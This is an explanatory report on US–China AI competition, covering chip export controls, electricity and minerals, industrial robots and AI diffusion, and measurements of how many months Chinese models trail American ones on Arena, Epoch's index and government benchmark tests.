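The rule may be legally weak because a company challenging it could cite two of BIS's earlier positions. BIS used to advise companies that selling computing capacity was a service outside the export regulations, since nobody ships anything to the user. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it authority over such services. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes that support as a sign that BIS thought it needed a new law.

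Trump still supports selling less advanced chips to China. On the day the government released the rule, he said, "Selling the other chips is a good thing, not a bad thing," according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*.

### Whether the controls work

Chinese developers provide some of the best evidence that the controls hold them back. In early 2026, Alibaba and Zhipu both named a shortage of compute as a key reason they trailed American companies. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in May that the shortage also made Chinese companies lose talent, because researchers prefer laboratories where they can run more experiments. Although these companies may have reasons to blame Washington for their difficulties, they would also have reasons to reassure investors that they were coping.

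Enforcement seems to reduce China's access to computing power. When Washington threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%, according to 80,000 Hours. According to Tom's Hardware, Bloomberg reported spare computing capacity in the region after the November crackdown on renting. This suggests that Chinese customers had been using much of that capacity and could not quickly replace it.

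Jensen Huang argues that Nvidia has lost its Chinese market because of the export controls, and that selling more chips would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Nvidia would profit from those sales, as 80,000 Hours points out, but the argument does not depend on his motives. DeepSeek is adapting its software to Huawei's chips. This work is expensive, and once a company has paid for it, it has less reason to return to Nvidia.

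China's makers of chipmaking equipment show the same effect. Rhodium finds that the top five Chinese suppliers' sales grew by an average of 36% a year over seven quarters from mid-2024, while the top five foreign suppliers' sales in China shrank by 3% a year. The Chinese company Naura overtook Tokyo Electron and the American firm KLA in the Chinese market for equipment other than lithography. The Chinese government has also set up a $47.5 billion fund to support the industry.

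But the controls did not cause all of this. China's memory industry began moving away from total dependence on foreign suppliers in 2015, seven years before the October 2022 rules. CXMT's share of world production capacity for ordinary memory has risen from 10% to over 16% since 2024, partly because its foreign rivals moved capacity to HBM for American data centres. The resulting shortage of ordinary memory raised prices and CXMT's revenue.

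Chinese suppliers have also made the least progress where the controls matter most. Naura makes nearly every type of chipmaking machine except lithography equipment, and foreign firms still hold about three-quarters of the Chinese market for chipmaking tools. The controls are probably reducing China's computing power now while adding to its effort to supply itself, which may make them less useful later. Nobody knows how long that will take. Supporters of the controls who expect AI to advance very quickly will care less about what happens in the 2030s than those who don't.

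Selling chips to China also leaves fewer for American companies that want them. Amazon expects to be short of computing power in 2026 and 2027. A chip that isn't sold to China therefore goes to another buyer, usually an American one. This weakens the claim that the controls simply reduce chip sales, at least while the shortage lasts.

### Whether electricity will decide the outcome

China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, and many people conclude that it will eventually lead in computing power. *The Weakest Link*, from the American advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues similarly that central planning could let China expand the power supply for data centres faster than America's market-driven system can, as it did with high-speed rail. Rhodium adds that China has been building roughly 100 gigawatts of coal power a year. Most of these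 plants run less than half of the time, so they could supply data centres without the wait for new construction.

Suppose an Nvidia GB200 chip needs 2 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, networking and cooling. One gigawatt, or a million kilowatts, would then run 500,000 chips. Huawei's systems need about 2.5 times as much energy for the same work, so a gigawatt would provide only as much computing power with them as 200,000 Nvidia chips do.

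| What one extra gigawatt powers | Computing power, in Nvidia GB200 chips |
|---|---|
| Nvidia GB200 systems | 500,000 |
| Huawei CloudMatrix systems | Equivalent of 200,000 |
| A data centre with no chips | 0 |

Huawei's chips use more power for each unit of compute, as the middle row shows. China can make up for this at home by burning more coal, provided that Huawei can make enough chips. This is harder abroad, because many foreign customers are short of power.

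The last row is closer to China's present problem. In Rhodium's optimistic forecast, China makes dies for about 6 million Ascend chips in 2027. If each chip also needed 2 kilowatts, together they would use 12 gigawatts, less than 5% of the 280 gigawatts that Rhodium expects China to have available for data centres by 2030. In the pessimistic forecast, the chips would need under 1%. Several years of growing production would raise these shares, but Huawei would have to expand enormously before electricity became the limit.

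When Chinese developers rent computing power in Malaysia to train a model, they use Malaysian electricity, so China's surplus does not help them. China's grid is much larger than America's, but its data centres have so far used less electricity. American data centres consumed an estimated 184 to 231 terawatt-hours in 2024, and Chinese ones about 140, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. Those figures include data centres that have little to do with AI.

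The claim would be much stronger if China solved its chip problem. Rhodium projects that China will have more than twice as much available power as the United States, so China could then install less efficient chips in huge numbers. Electricity could decide the outcome in that case, but only after SMIC's yields, Huawei's designs and CXMT's memory had all improved.

### The American grid

American companies can get the best chips but may wait years for the power to run them. A developer of a new power plant or data centre usually has to join an *interconnection queue*, a waiting list for studies of how the project would affect the grid. The developer also needs site permits, transformers and perhaps gas turbines, and the makers of this equipment have long backlogs of orders. Rhodium expects these delays to prevent the United States from adding much more power before 2030 than companies have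 already planned.

The more efficient the chips, the more computing power is lost when electricity arrives late. In the example above, a year's delay to one gigawatt keeps 500,000 Nvidia chips idle for that year. China would lose the same computing power from a year's delay to 2.5 gigawatts of Huawei systems. The United States also has a much larger base of computing power, so grid delays could slow its growth and narrow its lead without China catching up immediately.

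Data centres can get around part of the queue by generating electricity on site. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan opens federal land to data centres and speeds up environmental reviews, and Japanese and South Korean manufacturers are preparing to make more grid equipment. Advanced nuclear and geothermal plants could help in the 2030s. Brookings is less certain that demand will keep growing at the present rate. Its *Interwoven frontiers* notes that the electricity use of American data centres stayed roughly flat from 2005 to 2016, because more efficient machines offset the growth in the number of centres, and then more than doubled between 2017 and 2023 as companies adopted AI hardware that uses a lot of electricity.

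A breakthrough in efficient training could slow demand again. It would probably help both countries. Brookings doubts that it would stay secret for long, because researchers in the field publish so much.

### Rare earths and other minerals

China could also affect American computing power through its position in mineral refining. It is the leading refiner of 19 of the 20 minerals that the International Energy Agency considers strategic, and in 2023 it processed 99% of the world's heavy rare earths, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. Manufacturers use rare earths in the magnets inside data-centre cooling systems, wind turbines and chipmaking machines. The quantities are small, but a missing magnet can stop an expensive machine from working.

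In October 2025 China's commerce ministry said it would require licences for magnets made anywhere in the world if they, or products containing them, included as little as 0.1% Chinese dysprosium or terbium. Nearly all of these magnets contain one of the two metals, and China refines almost all of both. The ministry was claiming legal authority over products because of what went into them, as the United States does with foreign-made chips. Rhodium doubts that China could enforce such a rule everywhere but thinks the threat of selective enforcement might be enough to influence other governments.

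The two sides then paused some of their measures. China delayed the magnet rule by a year under a trade truce in November 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended its Affiliates Rule, which covered companies at least half-owned by firms on the Entity List, until 9 November 2026.

China's mineral controls have the same weakness as America's chip controls, because both give customers a reason to find another supplier. The companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres could help finance new mines and refineries by promising to buy the output, and governments could guarantee a minimum price. But progress has been slow. China provided about 90% of the growth in the world's supply of cobalt, graphite and rare earths after 2020, so the world became more dependent on it while Western governments were trying to reduce their dependence.

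## Manufacturing, robots and the adoption of AI

China installs more factory robots each year than the rest of the world combined, and its government has set targets for spreading AI through the economy. Many analysts think this matters more than having the best model, because they expect the largest gains to go to the country that uses a technology most widely, whoever invented it. The spread of a technology, which economists call *diffusion*, is usually slow because companies have to buy equipment, retrain staff and reorganise their work before they benefit.

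### Jeffrey Ding's diffusion theory

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, developed this argument in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. He focuses on general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which keep improving, have uses in most industries and combine well with other inventions. He argues that a country can overtake the leading power by spreading such a technology through its economy faster than its rivals do, because productivity then rises in many industries at once. On the older "leading sector" view, power goes to the country that dominates the newest industries.

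*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reviews Ding's book and its historical cases, and includes his reply. Britain did well in the First Industrial Revolution because mechanisation spread across its economy. It had many mechanical engineers, and mechanics' institutes taught engineering in evening lectures.

In the late nineteenth century, Germany had the best chemists and a celebrated chemical industry, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding attributes this largely to machine tools, which cut and shape metal. They let American factories make interchangeable parts, so workers no longer had to file each part by hand until it fitted. Electricity, from the same period, shows why new technologies spread slowly. Factories gained little from replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor. They gained much more once they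 gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor, which took decades.

Japan is Ding's example of a country that led in new industries but did not overtake the United States. Its firms dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, and in the early 1990s its output per person reached about 85% of the American level. But computers spread more widely and quickly through the American economy, which then had a productivity boom.

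Ding argues that diffusion depends mainly on a broad base of engineers who can adapt the technology to their own industries. He calls the education and training that produce them "skill infrastructure". In the computer age, this consisted more of ordinary computer science degrees than of a few elite laboratories. He also suggests, more tentatively, that decentralised systems of science and education may respond better when industry needs new skills.

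Ding thinks the United States is "well positioned to win" the contest to spread AI, although people often cite his theory in support of China's strategy. He believes China has a *diffusion deficit*, which ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, explains as being strong at innovating but weak at spreading innovations. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, he points to China's limited adoption of earlier information technologies, regulatory obstacles and a shortage of skilled workers.

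One reviewer, Daniel Drezner, argues that the theory is of little use to governments if they can recognise a general-purpose technology only in hindsight. Ding answers that patent records can help, because they show how many technical fields have begun to use a technology's vocabulary. Another reviewer, David Kang, points out that China has four times the American population, so it could match the US economy with a quarter of its output per person. Ding replies that a country's power depends on efficiency as well as size. He adds that China's economy is about 65% as large as America's, while Japan's reached 71%.

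Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask whether AI is a special case because it can replace workers and perhaps drive its own spread. This may be the most serious problem for applying the theory to AI. If AI systems can adapt AI to each industry, a country will need fewer trained engineers, and AI could spread much faster than electricity did.

Ding (2023) told the US Senate's intelligence committee that his theory was about economic growth and had less bearing on other ways AI could affect national security. For example, an intelligence agency could benefit from a model that finds weaknesses in an enemy's software even if no company used it.

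### China's targets for AI Plus

AI Plus is the Chinese government's programme for spreading the use of AI. American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* gives its main targets as 70% "deep integration" of AI in six key areas by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Rhodium Group dates the second target to 2029 and describes both as penetration rates for AI agents, applications and devices. It considers the targets vague and hard to quantify. A factory with one AI camera and one run largely by AI might both count as having adopted it, so China could reach 70% without much change in how people work.

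The Chinese government's plan for manufacturing, issued in January 2026, calls for factories to be using three to five general-purpose industrial models by 2027. By then it also aims to have 1,000 AI agents for industry and 500 demonstration projects in sectors such as steel, cars and pharmaceuticals. American Affairs advises treating these numbers as signs of what Beijing wants, since local officials decide the details.

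Local governments offer money to meet these aims. Many issue vouchers that typically cover 30% to 60% of the cost of renting computing power to train models. Hangzhou, the home of DeepSeek and Alibaba, pays a developer 1 million yuan (about $140,000) for making a model open source, and 5 million yuan for a product used in manufacturing or heavy industry. Officials win promotion through visible results in the sectors Beijing has chosen, which gives them a reason to encourage the use of AI, but also to overstate how much it is used.

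In *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire*, Singer argues that spreading AI throughout Chinese society could bring enormous growth but also accelerate social unrest. China's ageing population might reduce this danger in factories, where robots can take jobs that employers struggle to fill, but it would do less to help graduates looking for office work.

### Robots

China installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, or 59% of the world total, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Installs 59 Percent of World's Industrial Robots* (2026). The federation, an industry trade body, expects Chinese installations to grow by 5% to 10% a year until 2029. The United States came second with almost 38,500, just ahead of Japan, according to InfoCom's *Στα 5 εκατ. τα βιομηχανικά ρομπότ που λειτουργούσαν παγκοσμίως το 2025* (2026).

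The gap is smaller in the car industry, though still wide. Chinese carmakers installed 78,900 robots in 2025 and American carmakers 13,500, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026). China's electronics industry installed even more, at 96,400.

China also makes many of its own robots. Chinese suppliers sold 15% more robots than in 2024, but foreign suppliers' installations grew by 27%, so the Chinese share fell from 57% to 55%. InfoCom reports this decline. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026), a state-media report, omits it and says that Chinese suppliers continued to expand their presence at home.

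Adjusting for the number of factory workers changes the comparison. Klaassen and McDonald (2026), in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, write that China has overtaken Germany and Japan in *robot density*, the number of robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers. In June 2026, however, the International Federation of Robotics put China's density at 166, compared with 449 in Germany and 446 in Japan. The United States also ranked ahead of China.

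| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots installed in 2025 | 354,000 | Almost 38,500 |
| Industrial robots in operation in 2024 | 2,027,200 | 393,700 |
| Manufacturing workers | About 105 million | About 13 million |
| Robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers | 193 | 303 |

The table's last row divides CSIS's counts of working robots by the numbers of workers that Klaassen and McDonald give. The result for China is somewhat higher than the federation's 166 but still well below the American figure. China's density depends heavily on who counts as a factory worker, and it would exceed Germany's if China's manufacturing workforce were smaller than about 45 million. The total number of robots better indicates how much a country can produce, while density better indicates how far its factories have automated.

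None of these figures measures the use of advanced AI. An industrial robot is usually a programmable arm that welds, paints or moves parts, and most repeat motions that an engineer has set in advance. They do not need a language model, and many factories had them decades before ChatGPT. Still, a country with many robots has engineers who know how to automate a production line, which should help it adopt smarter machines later.

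Humanoid robots depend more on AI because their makers want them to handle unfamiliar objects and move around places built for people. Beijing is preparing for large-scale production. In March 2026 China's industry ministry set up a technical committee for humanoids and released the first national system of standards for the industry, according to American Affairs. Rhodium Group expects China to become the main assembly hub for many kinds of AI-controlled machines because its electronics manufacturers can change designs and scale up production quickly.

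The number of humanoid robots a company makes is a poor measure of how useful they are. A robot bought for laboratory experiments or to greet visitors counts as much as one that works a full shift. Better measures would be how many hours humanoids work without human help and whether customers order more after the first trial.

### Adoption, revenue and open-weight models

Surveys disagree about which country uses AI more. CSIS compares three of them:

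| Survey | What it counted | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024 | Organisations using generative AI | 83% | 65% |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | Use of AI by organisations | 56% (Greater China) | 57% (North America) |
| Microsoft, November 2025 | Working-age people using AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |

The results differ partly because the surveys measured different things. Companies can adopt AI even if most people in their country do not use it, so the first and last results could both be right. Even in the SAS survey, where China had its largest lead, slightly more American organisations had fully implemented AI. Microsoft's percentages are higher for the United States, but they imply about 150 million users in China and 58 million in America. The percentage is closer to what Ding means by diffusion, although the total matters to a company selling AI.

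AI use is also growing so fast that a survey from 2024 or 2025 is weak evidence about late 2026. McKinsey found that commercial use had risen from 19% to 56% of organisations in Greater China and from 16% to 57% in North America. An organisation might also count as "using AI" only because a few employees write emails with a chatbot.

Revenue is a stricter test, because customers must find a product worth paying for, but it understates the adoption of Chinese AI. When a manufacturer downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own servers, the developer may earn nothing, however much the manufacturer benefits. Chinese companies also charge less, so the same amount of use brings in less money. Revenue is therefore a better measure of who can finance the next model than of whose economy benefits most from AI.

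Investors expect American companies to earn more than Chinese ones. According to CSIS, Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi were together worth $1.22 trillion on 2 January 2026, less than Tesla. Part of the gap may come from Chinese industrial policy, since investors cannot tell how long the subsidies will last.

JPMorganChase estimates that US firms spent $490 billion on AI in 2025, but in May 2026 it still saw no sign of the expected productivity gains in the economy as a whole. Ding's theory would predict this in the early years of a general-purpose technology, but the lack of gains could also mean that companies are spending too much.

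JPMorganChase says Chinese open models are winning customers around the world. Rhodium Group says open-weight models appeal to customers partly because they are cheap and partly because nobody can revoke access to them. American firms use Chinese models too. Airbnb, for instance, uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, according to CSIS, so some of America's success in adopting AI depends on Chinese models.

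Nobody can fully measure how much people use open-weight models. Websites that host the models can count downloads, but one download might serve a million customers or never be used. Services that run models for customers can count tokens, but they miss whatever companies run privately. Wide use of Chinese models gives China less control than its share of downloads might suggest, because a foreign company that has the weights does not have to send data or money to China.

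### Whether China is years ahead

Klaassen and McDonald argue that China "may already be years ahead" in deployment. Their strongest evidence is that China has 18 fully automated port terminals and is building 27 more, and that 260 hospitals use DeepSeek's models. Public trust may also help, because workers who distrust a system are more likely to resist or avoid it. In a 2025 survey by the communications firm Edelman, 72% of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States.

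They contrast this with the United States and Europe, where they say only 40% of firms have integrated AI into their work, but they give no matching figure for Chinese firms. They also cite an MIT report that 95% of American AI deployments had no measurable effect on profit or loss. That is a serious criticism of how American companies use AI, but it would be evidence of a Chinese lead only if Chinese deployments did better by the same measure.

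CSIS replies that a Chinese advantage in diffusion is unproven. It accepts that China is far ahead in robots, but argues that the United States leads in cloud computing and that China's low rate of cloud adoption makes AI harder to spread. A cloud provider can update a model once for thousands of customers, while companies that run their own servers have to buy the hardware and install each update themselves.

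CSIS makes the stronger argument about AI in general. China leads in automating factories and ports, but much of that automation does not depend on recent AI, and the surveys do not show Chinese companies consistently ahead. Klaassen and McDonald may still prove right about the future if experience with robots makes it easier to use new AI in physical work.

### Whether factories will improve AI

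Some Chinese researchers expect factories to help improve AI models as well as use them. They favour *embodied AI*, the idea that AI should learn by acting in the physical world. American Affairs reports that its supporters tend to doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI, and put more hope in robots and self-driving cars that improve through experience. China's current five-year plan mentions embodied AI, but Beijing has not committed to any single approach.

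For China's factories to give it an advantage in training robots, they would have to produce data that teach a model something new. A welding arm that repeats the same movement all day produces nearly the same record each time. A robot that sorts mixed objects and sometimes drops them produces more useful data, if it records what it saw, what it did and whether it succeeded. The factory's owner must be willing to share the data, which may reveal trade secrets, and a developer needs enough chips to train a model on the data. What the model learns must also carry over to other tasks. China's advantage would shrink if developers could train robots just as well in simulations.

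CSIS suggests that earlier productivity gains in factories might also help pay for AI research and support further progress in models and infrastructure. But fierce competition in China often forces companies to pass such gains on to customers. In the electric car industry, which Beijing has supported heavily, buyers got cheap cars but total profits fell by 33% between 2017 and 2024, leaving manufacturers with less to invest.

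Klaassen and McDonald emphasise the practical knowledge that engineers gain when they design products close to where workers make them. They argue that the United States lost much of this knowledge when it moved production to Asia. Their argument is convincing for drones and batteries, and probably for robots, but less so for language models, whose developers can experiment without a factory.

Better models could also make existing factories more valuable. Suppose a new model made every industrial robot 10% more productive. Based on the 2024 figures, China would gain the equivalent of about 203,000 extra robots and the United States about 39,000. American robots would have to become more than 50% more productive to match China's gain. An American lead in models could therefore help Chinese manufacturing more than American manufacturing, as long as Chinese factories could use the American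 models or close substitutes.

Better models might make Chinese factories easier to copy. Much of China's strength comes from experienced engineers and suppliers who know how to solve production problems. If a model could give a new team in Ohio the same knowledge, companies could more easily build factories near their American customers. They would still need materials, machines and people to install them, so China's advantage would not disappear quickly.

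Rhodium Group argues that China's strengths in AI-controlled machines depend on access to foreign markets. If the United States and its allies restricted Chinese connected devices on security grounds, Chinese factories could produce more than their customers can buy, and better AI would only add to the surplus.

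## How far Chinese models are behind American ones

Estimates from 2026 of how far the best Chinese models trail the best American ones range from almost nothing to nine months. Stanford University's annual AI Index report found in April that the gap had largely closed, according to Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). Epoch AI puts the average gap since 2023 at seven months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) measured a gap of about eight months in the spring. In November Tom's Hardware wrote that the gap could grow to nine.

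These estimates differ mainly because they measure different things. Stanford's headline figure comes from people's votes on which of two answers they prefer. Epoch and CAISI combine the results of many tests and convert them into a gap in months. The nine-month figure is a forecast of what might happen if American restrictions hold back Chinese developers.

### Arena votes

Arena is a website where a visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena turns these votes into a score for each model, on the kind of scale that chess uses to rate players. Only the difference between two scores has a meaning. If the difference is *d* points, the higher-scoring model should win this share of their direct comparisons, leaving ties aside:

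1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

An automated digest on Caixin's page gives the figures behind Stanford's finding. In March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led with 1,503 points, 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0. This puts the Chinese model at about 1,464, or 39 points behind. With *d* = 39 the formula gives 0.556, so voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time.

The 2.7% figure is meaningless because the zero on Arena's scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would shrink the American lead to 1.6%, and subtracting 1,000 would raise it to 8.4%, but each model would still win exactly as often as before. In February 2025, according to the same digest, DeepSeek-R1 trailed OpenAI's o1 by 0.4%, or about 6 points, which implies a 51% win rate for o1. The American lead on Arena was still small in March 2026, but it had grown.

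Arena is good at showing which answers people like but much worse at showing which models can do difficult tasks, because most visitors ask ordinary questions and few can check a long proof or a large program. If two models both answer an easy question well, the vote between them is close to random, even if they differ greatly on hard problems.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, shows how much this matters. It beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's test of front-end coding, which is largely a matter of making attractive web pages, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, an American model seven months older. That result comes from a pseudonymous analyst, scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

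### The Epoch and Artificial Analysis indexes

Most other comparisons use *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks that a computer or an expert can mark. Each benchmark covers only one kind of work, so analysts combine several into a single score, and how they combine them greatly affects the measured gap between Chinese and American models.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses item response theory, a method from school testing for comparing pupils who took different tests. Such a method is needed because half marks on a hard test may show more ability than high marks on an easy one. Epoch treats each model as a pupil and each benchmark as a test. It estimates a capability score for each model, and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark. The *difficulty* is the capability a model needs to score 50%, and the *slope* is how sharply scores rise as capability increases. Epoch chooses the estimates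 that together best fit all the known results. A model doesn't need a result on every benchmark, and an easy benchmark on which all strong models do well has little effect on how those models rank.

This scale has no natural zero either. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150, and calculates all other scores relative to those two. According to Epoch, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Models without this ability improved by 6 points a year. At 14 points a year, one point equals about 26 days of progress.

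An ECI score is only as reliable as the benchmarks behind it. Its margin of error can also be very wide for models that few people have tested. Epoch's 90% interval for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max runs from 140.5 to 157.8, a range equal to more than a year of progress at the current rate.

Artificial Analysis, the testing firm, chooses how much each benchmark counts in its Intelligence Index. As scaling01 points out, tests of short coding problems and of agents (models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks) made up 58% of the index in July 2026. The index also doesn't adjust for each benchmark's difficulty. For these reasons, scaling01 considers it a measure of everyday usefulness rather than general capability.

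Estimates of how far Kimi K3 trails the American frontier depend heavily on the index used. Using the Artificial Analysis scores, scaling01 found it 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. The same method gave 4.4 to 5.3 months with a preliminary ECI score. A company choosing a model for office work may reasonably care more about the smaller gap, but the ECI is the better guide to which country can build the most capable systems, because it gives more credit for success on hard tests.

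### The American and British governments' tests

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, and Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese frontier models, according to NIST, its parent agency. It therefore works for one of the two competitors. However, it committed to a set of benchmarks before seeing the results, and some of its tests use questions that no developer could have studied.

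In April 2026 CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Like Epoch, it used item response theory, but in a simpler form. Each model has a capability θ and each task has a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. All five fields count equally.

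CAISI then converts the results to a scale on which every 400 points multiply the *odds* of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times better, so on a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

| Benchmark | Task | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
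|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| GPQA Diamond | Advanced science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking puzzles | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (not public) | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private set) | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |

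All three models score close to full marks on the test in the first row, so it can no longer separate them, and their similar scores don't show that the gap has closed. V4 is more than 30 percentage points behind GPT-5.5 on each of the last two tests, whose questions are not freely available.

On the benchmarks DeepSeek selected for its own report, V4 was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI found it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond, so a faulty test set-up is unlikely to explain the difference.

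Epoch's scores support CAISI's reading of V4. In the 1 September 2026 edition of Epoch's index, V4 Pro has 149.2 points, within a point of GPT-5, which came out eight and a half months earlier. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model released four days before V4 Pro, has a higher score of 151.0. That puts it ahead of GPT-5 Pro, which came out about six and a half months before K2.6. The margins of error for the two Chinese models overlap, so their order is uncertain, but the choice of which one to compare with American models could change the apparent gap by two months.

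The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which concentrates on dangerous abilities such as hacking, tested Kimi K3 with CAISI in July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a wide gap between K3 and the leading models. One test, ExploitBench, contains 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages, and gives credit for each stage of turning a flaw into an attack. K3 never reached the last stage, running its own code on the target, while the leading models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

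The other test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which takes an expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17 and the leading American models reached between steps 28 and 29. K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, and the two most reliable American models completed it in six and seven of theirs.

These tests cover only cybersecurity, and UK AISI and CAISI based K3's overall cyber score on ExploitBench alone. Nobody defended the simulated network. The testers also switched off the American models' safeguards, which normally block many hacking requests, while K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The results therefore compare the models' capabilities, and the gap in what an ordinary customer can get them to do is probably smaller.

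UK AISI has also estimated a gap, but for open-weight models rather than Chinese ones. It put that gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

### What "months behind" means

Even if the scores were exact, the gap in months would depend on how it is defined. DeepSeek-R1, the model that caused the fall in share prices in January 2025, is an example. These are the scores from Epoch AI's edition of 1 September 2026.

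| Model | Country | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | United States | 12 September 2024 | 135.8 |
| o1 | United States | 17 December 2024 | 142.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | 20 January 2025 | 139.7 |

When R1 came out, it scored higher than o1-preview, which was four months old, so China had taken four months to pass that level. But the first American model to score higher than R1 was o1, which was only one month old, so it is equally true that R1 was one month behind.

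In a third method, Epoch draws a straight line through the scores of the record-setting reasoning models, all of them American. The line reaches 139.7 points around 13 November 2024, a little over two months before R1's release. R1 was therefore one, two or four months behind, depending on the method.

Epoch AI's seven-month average appears to measure the gap from the release of the last leading American model that China had matched, the same method that gives four months for R1. For example, Epoch gives a 14-month gap for May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, released in March 2023. It treats scores within one point as equal. It also recalculates the gap every day, so the gap grows until a better Chinese model is released. Kimi K3 was therefore just over five months behind on its release in July 2026 but nearly seven months behind by 1 September.

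The trend line is probably best for following the gap over several years, because it depends less on the date of any one release. scaling01 also prefers it. But it assumes steady progress, so if a company makes a sudden advance, the line will show part of that advance as happening earlier than it did.

A gap in months also depends on how fast the leading models are improving. In May 2024 the best Chinese model, DeepSeek-V2, was 3 ECI points behind the best American one, but Epoch measured the gap as 14 months because American models had barely improved since GPT-4. When Kimi K3 came out, it was 5 points behind Fable 5, but American companies had covered those points in about five months, so the gap in months was much smaller.

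All of these methods measure how long ago American models were as good as Chinese ones are now. Another approach is to estimate how long China will need to reach today's American level. In July 2026, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its release. The backward-looking gap from the same trend lines was six months. The projected gap is longer because Chinese models were improving more slowly than American ones on the ECI. It is also less certain, since it relies on an estimated score for Mythos and assumes that Chinese developers keep improving at their past rate.

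### Sources of error

American companies sometimes hold back their best models, so public releases may understate their lead. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, but the company did not announce it until 7 April, and released it only to selected partners. It would have scored about 161 by scaling01's estimate. No generally available model reached that level until GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April, so anyone counting only public models would date this level of ability two months late.

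Chinese companies also have unreleased models, and a delay before release affects the comparison only if it is longer on one side. scaling01 thinks American developers spend more time on safety testing and suggests this might add a month to the true gap, though nobody outside the companies can check that figure.

Developers everywhere also have an incentive to get high scores on well-known tests. They can choose which results to publish, or train their models on similar tasks. Moonshot published results for Kimi K3 on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Twenty-four of the benchmarks tested vision or work as an agent, and none tested cybersecurity, where the British and American institutes later found K3 well behind.

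DeepSeek V4's weaker results on CAISI's private tests look like a sign that its developer prepared it for the public ones. Another possible explanation is that V4 is worse at long tasks such as PortBench, which requires a long series of correct steps. If so, a public version of PortBench would have given a similar result. Under either explanation, the public scores would overstate V4's ability, but under the second, its shorter answers would be as reliable as they seem.

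Changes to a test set can move the gap even if no company releases anything. In Epoch's data from the end of 2025, the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking was 1.7 points below OpenAI's o3. In the September 2026 edition it is 0.95 points below, which counts as equal under Epoch's one-point rule. Neither model had improved. Epoch had new results and re-estimated all the scores, so scores from different editions should not be compared.

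Artificial Analysis changed its index in the autumn of 2026 by adding tests on which Chinese models do worse. One of them measures how often a model invents facts, according to Tom's Hardware. This is useful to measure, but the American lead is larger on the new version partly because the tests changed, not because the models did.

Many estimates use open-weight models as a proxy for Chinese ones. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points, since January 2026. At 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take almost seven months, so the estimated lag depends heavily on how it is measured. The gap between open-weight and closed models also only approximates the gap between the two countries, because some American companies publish weights and some Chinese companies don't.

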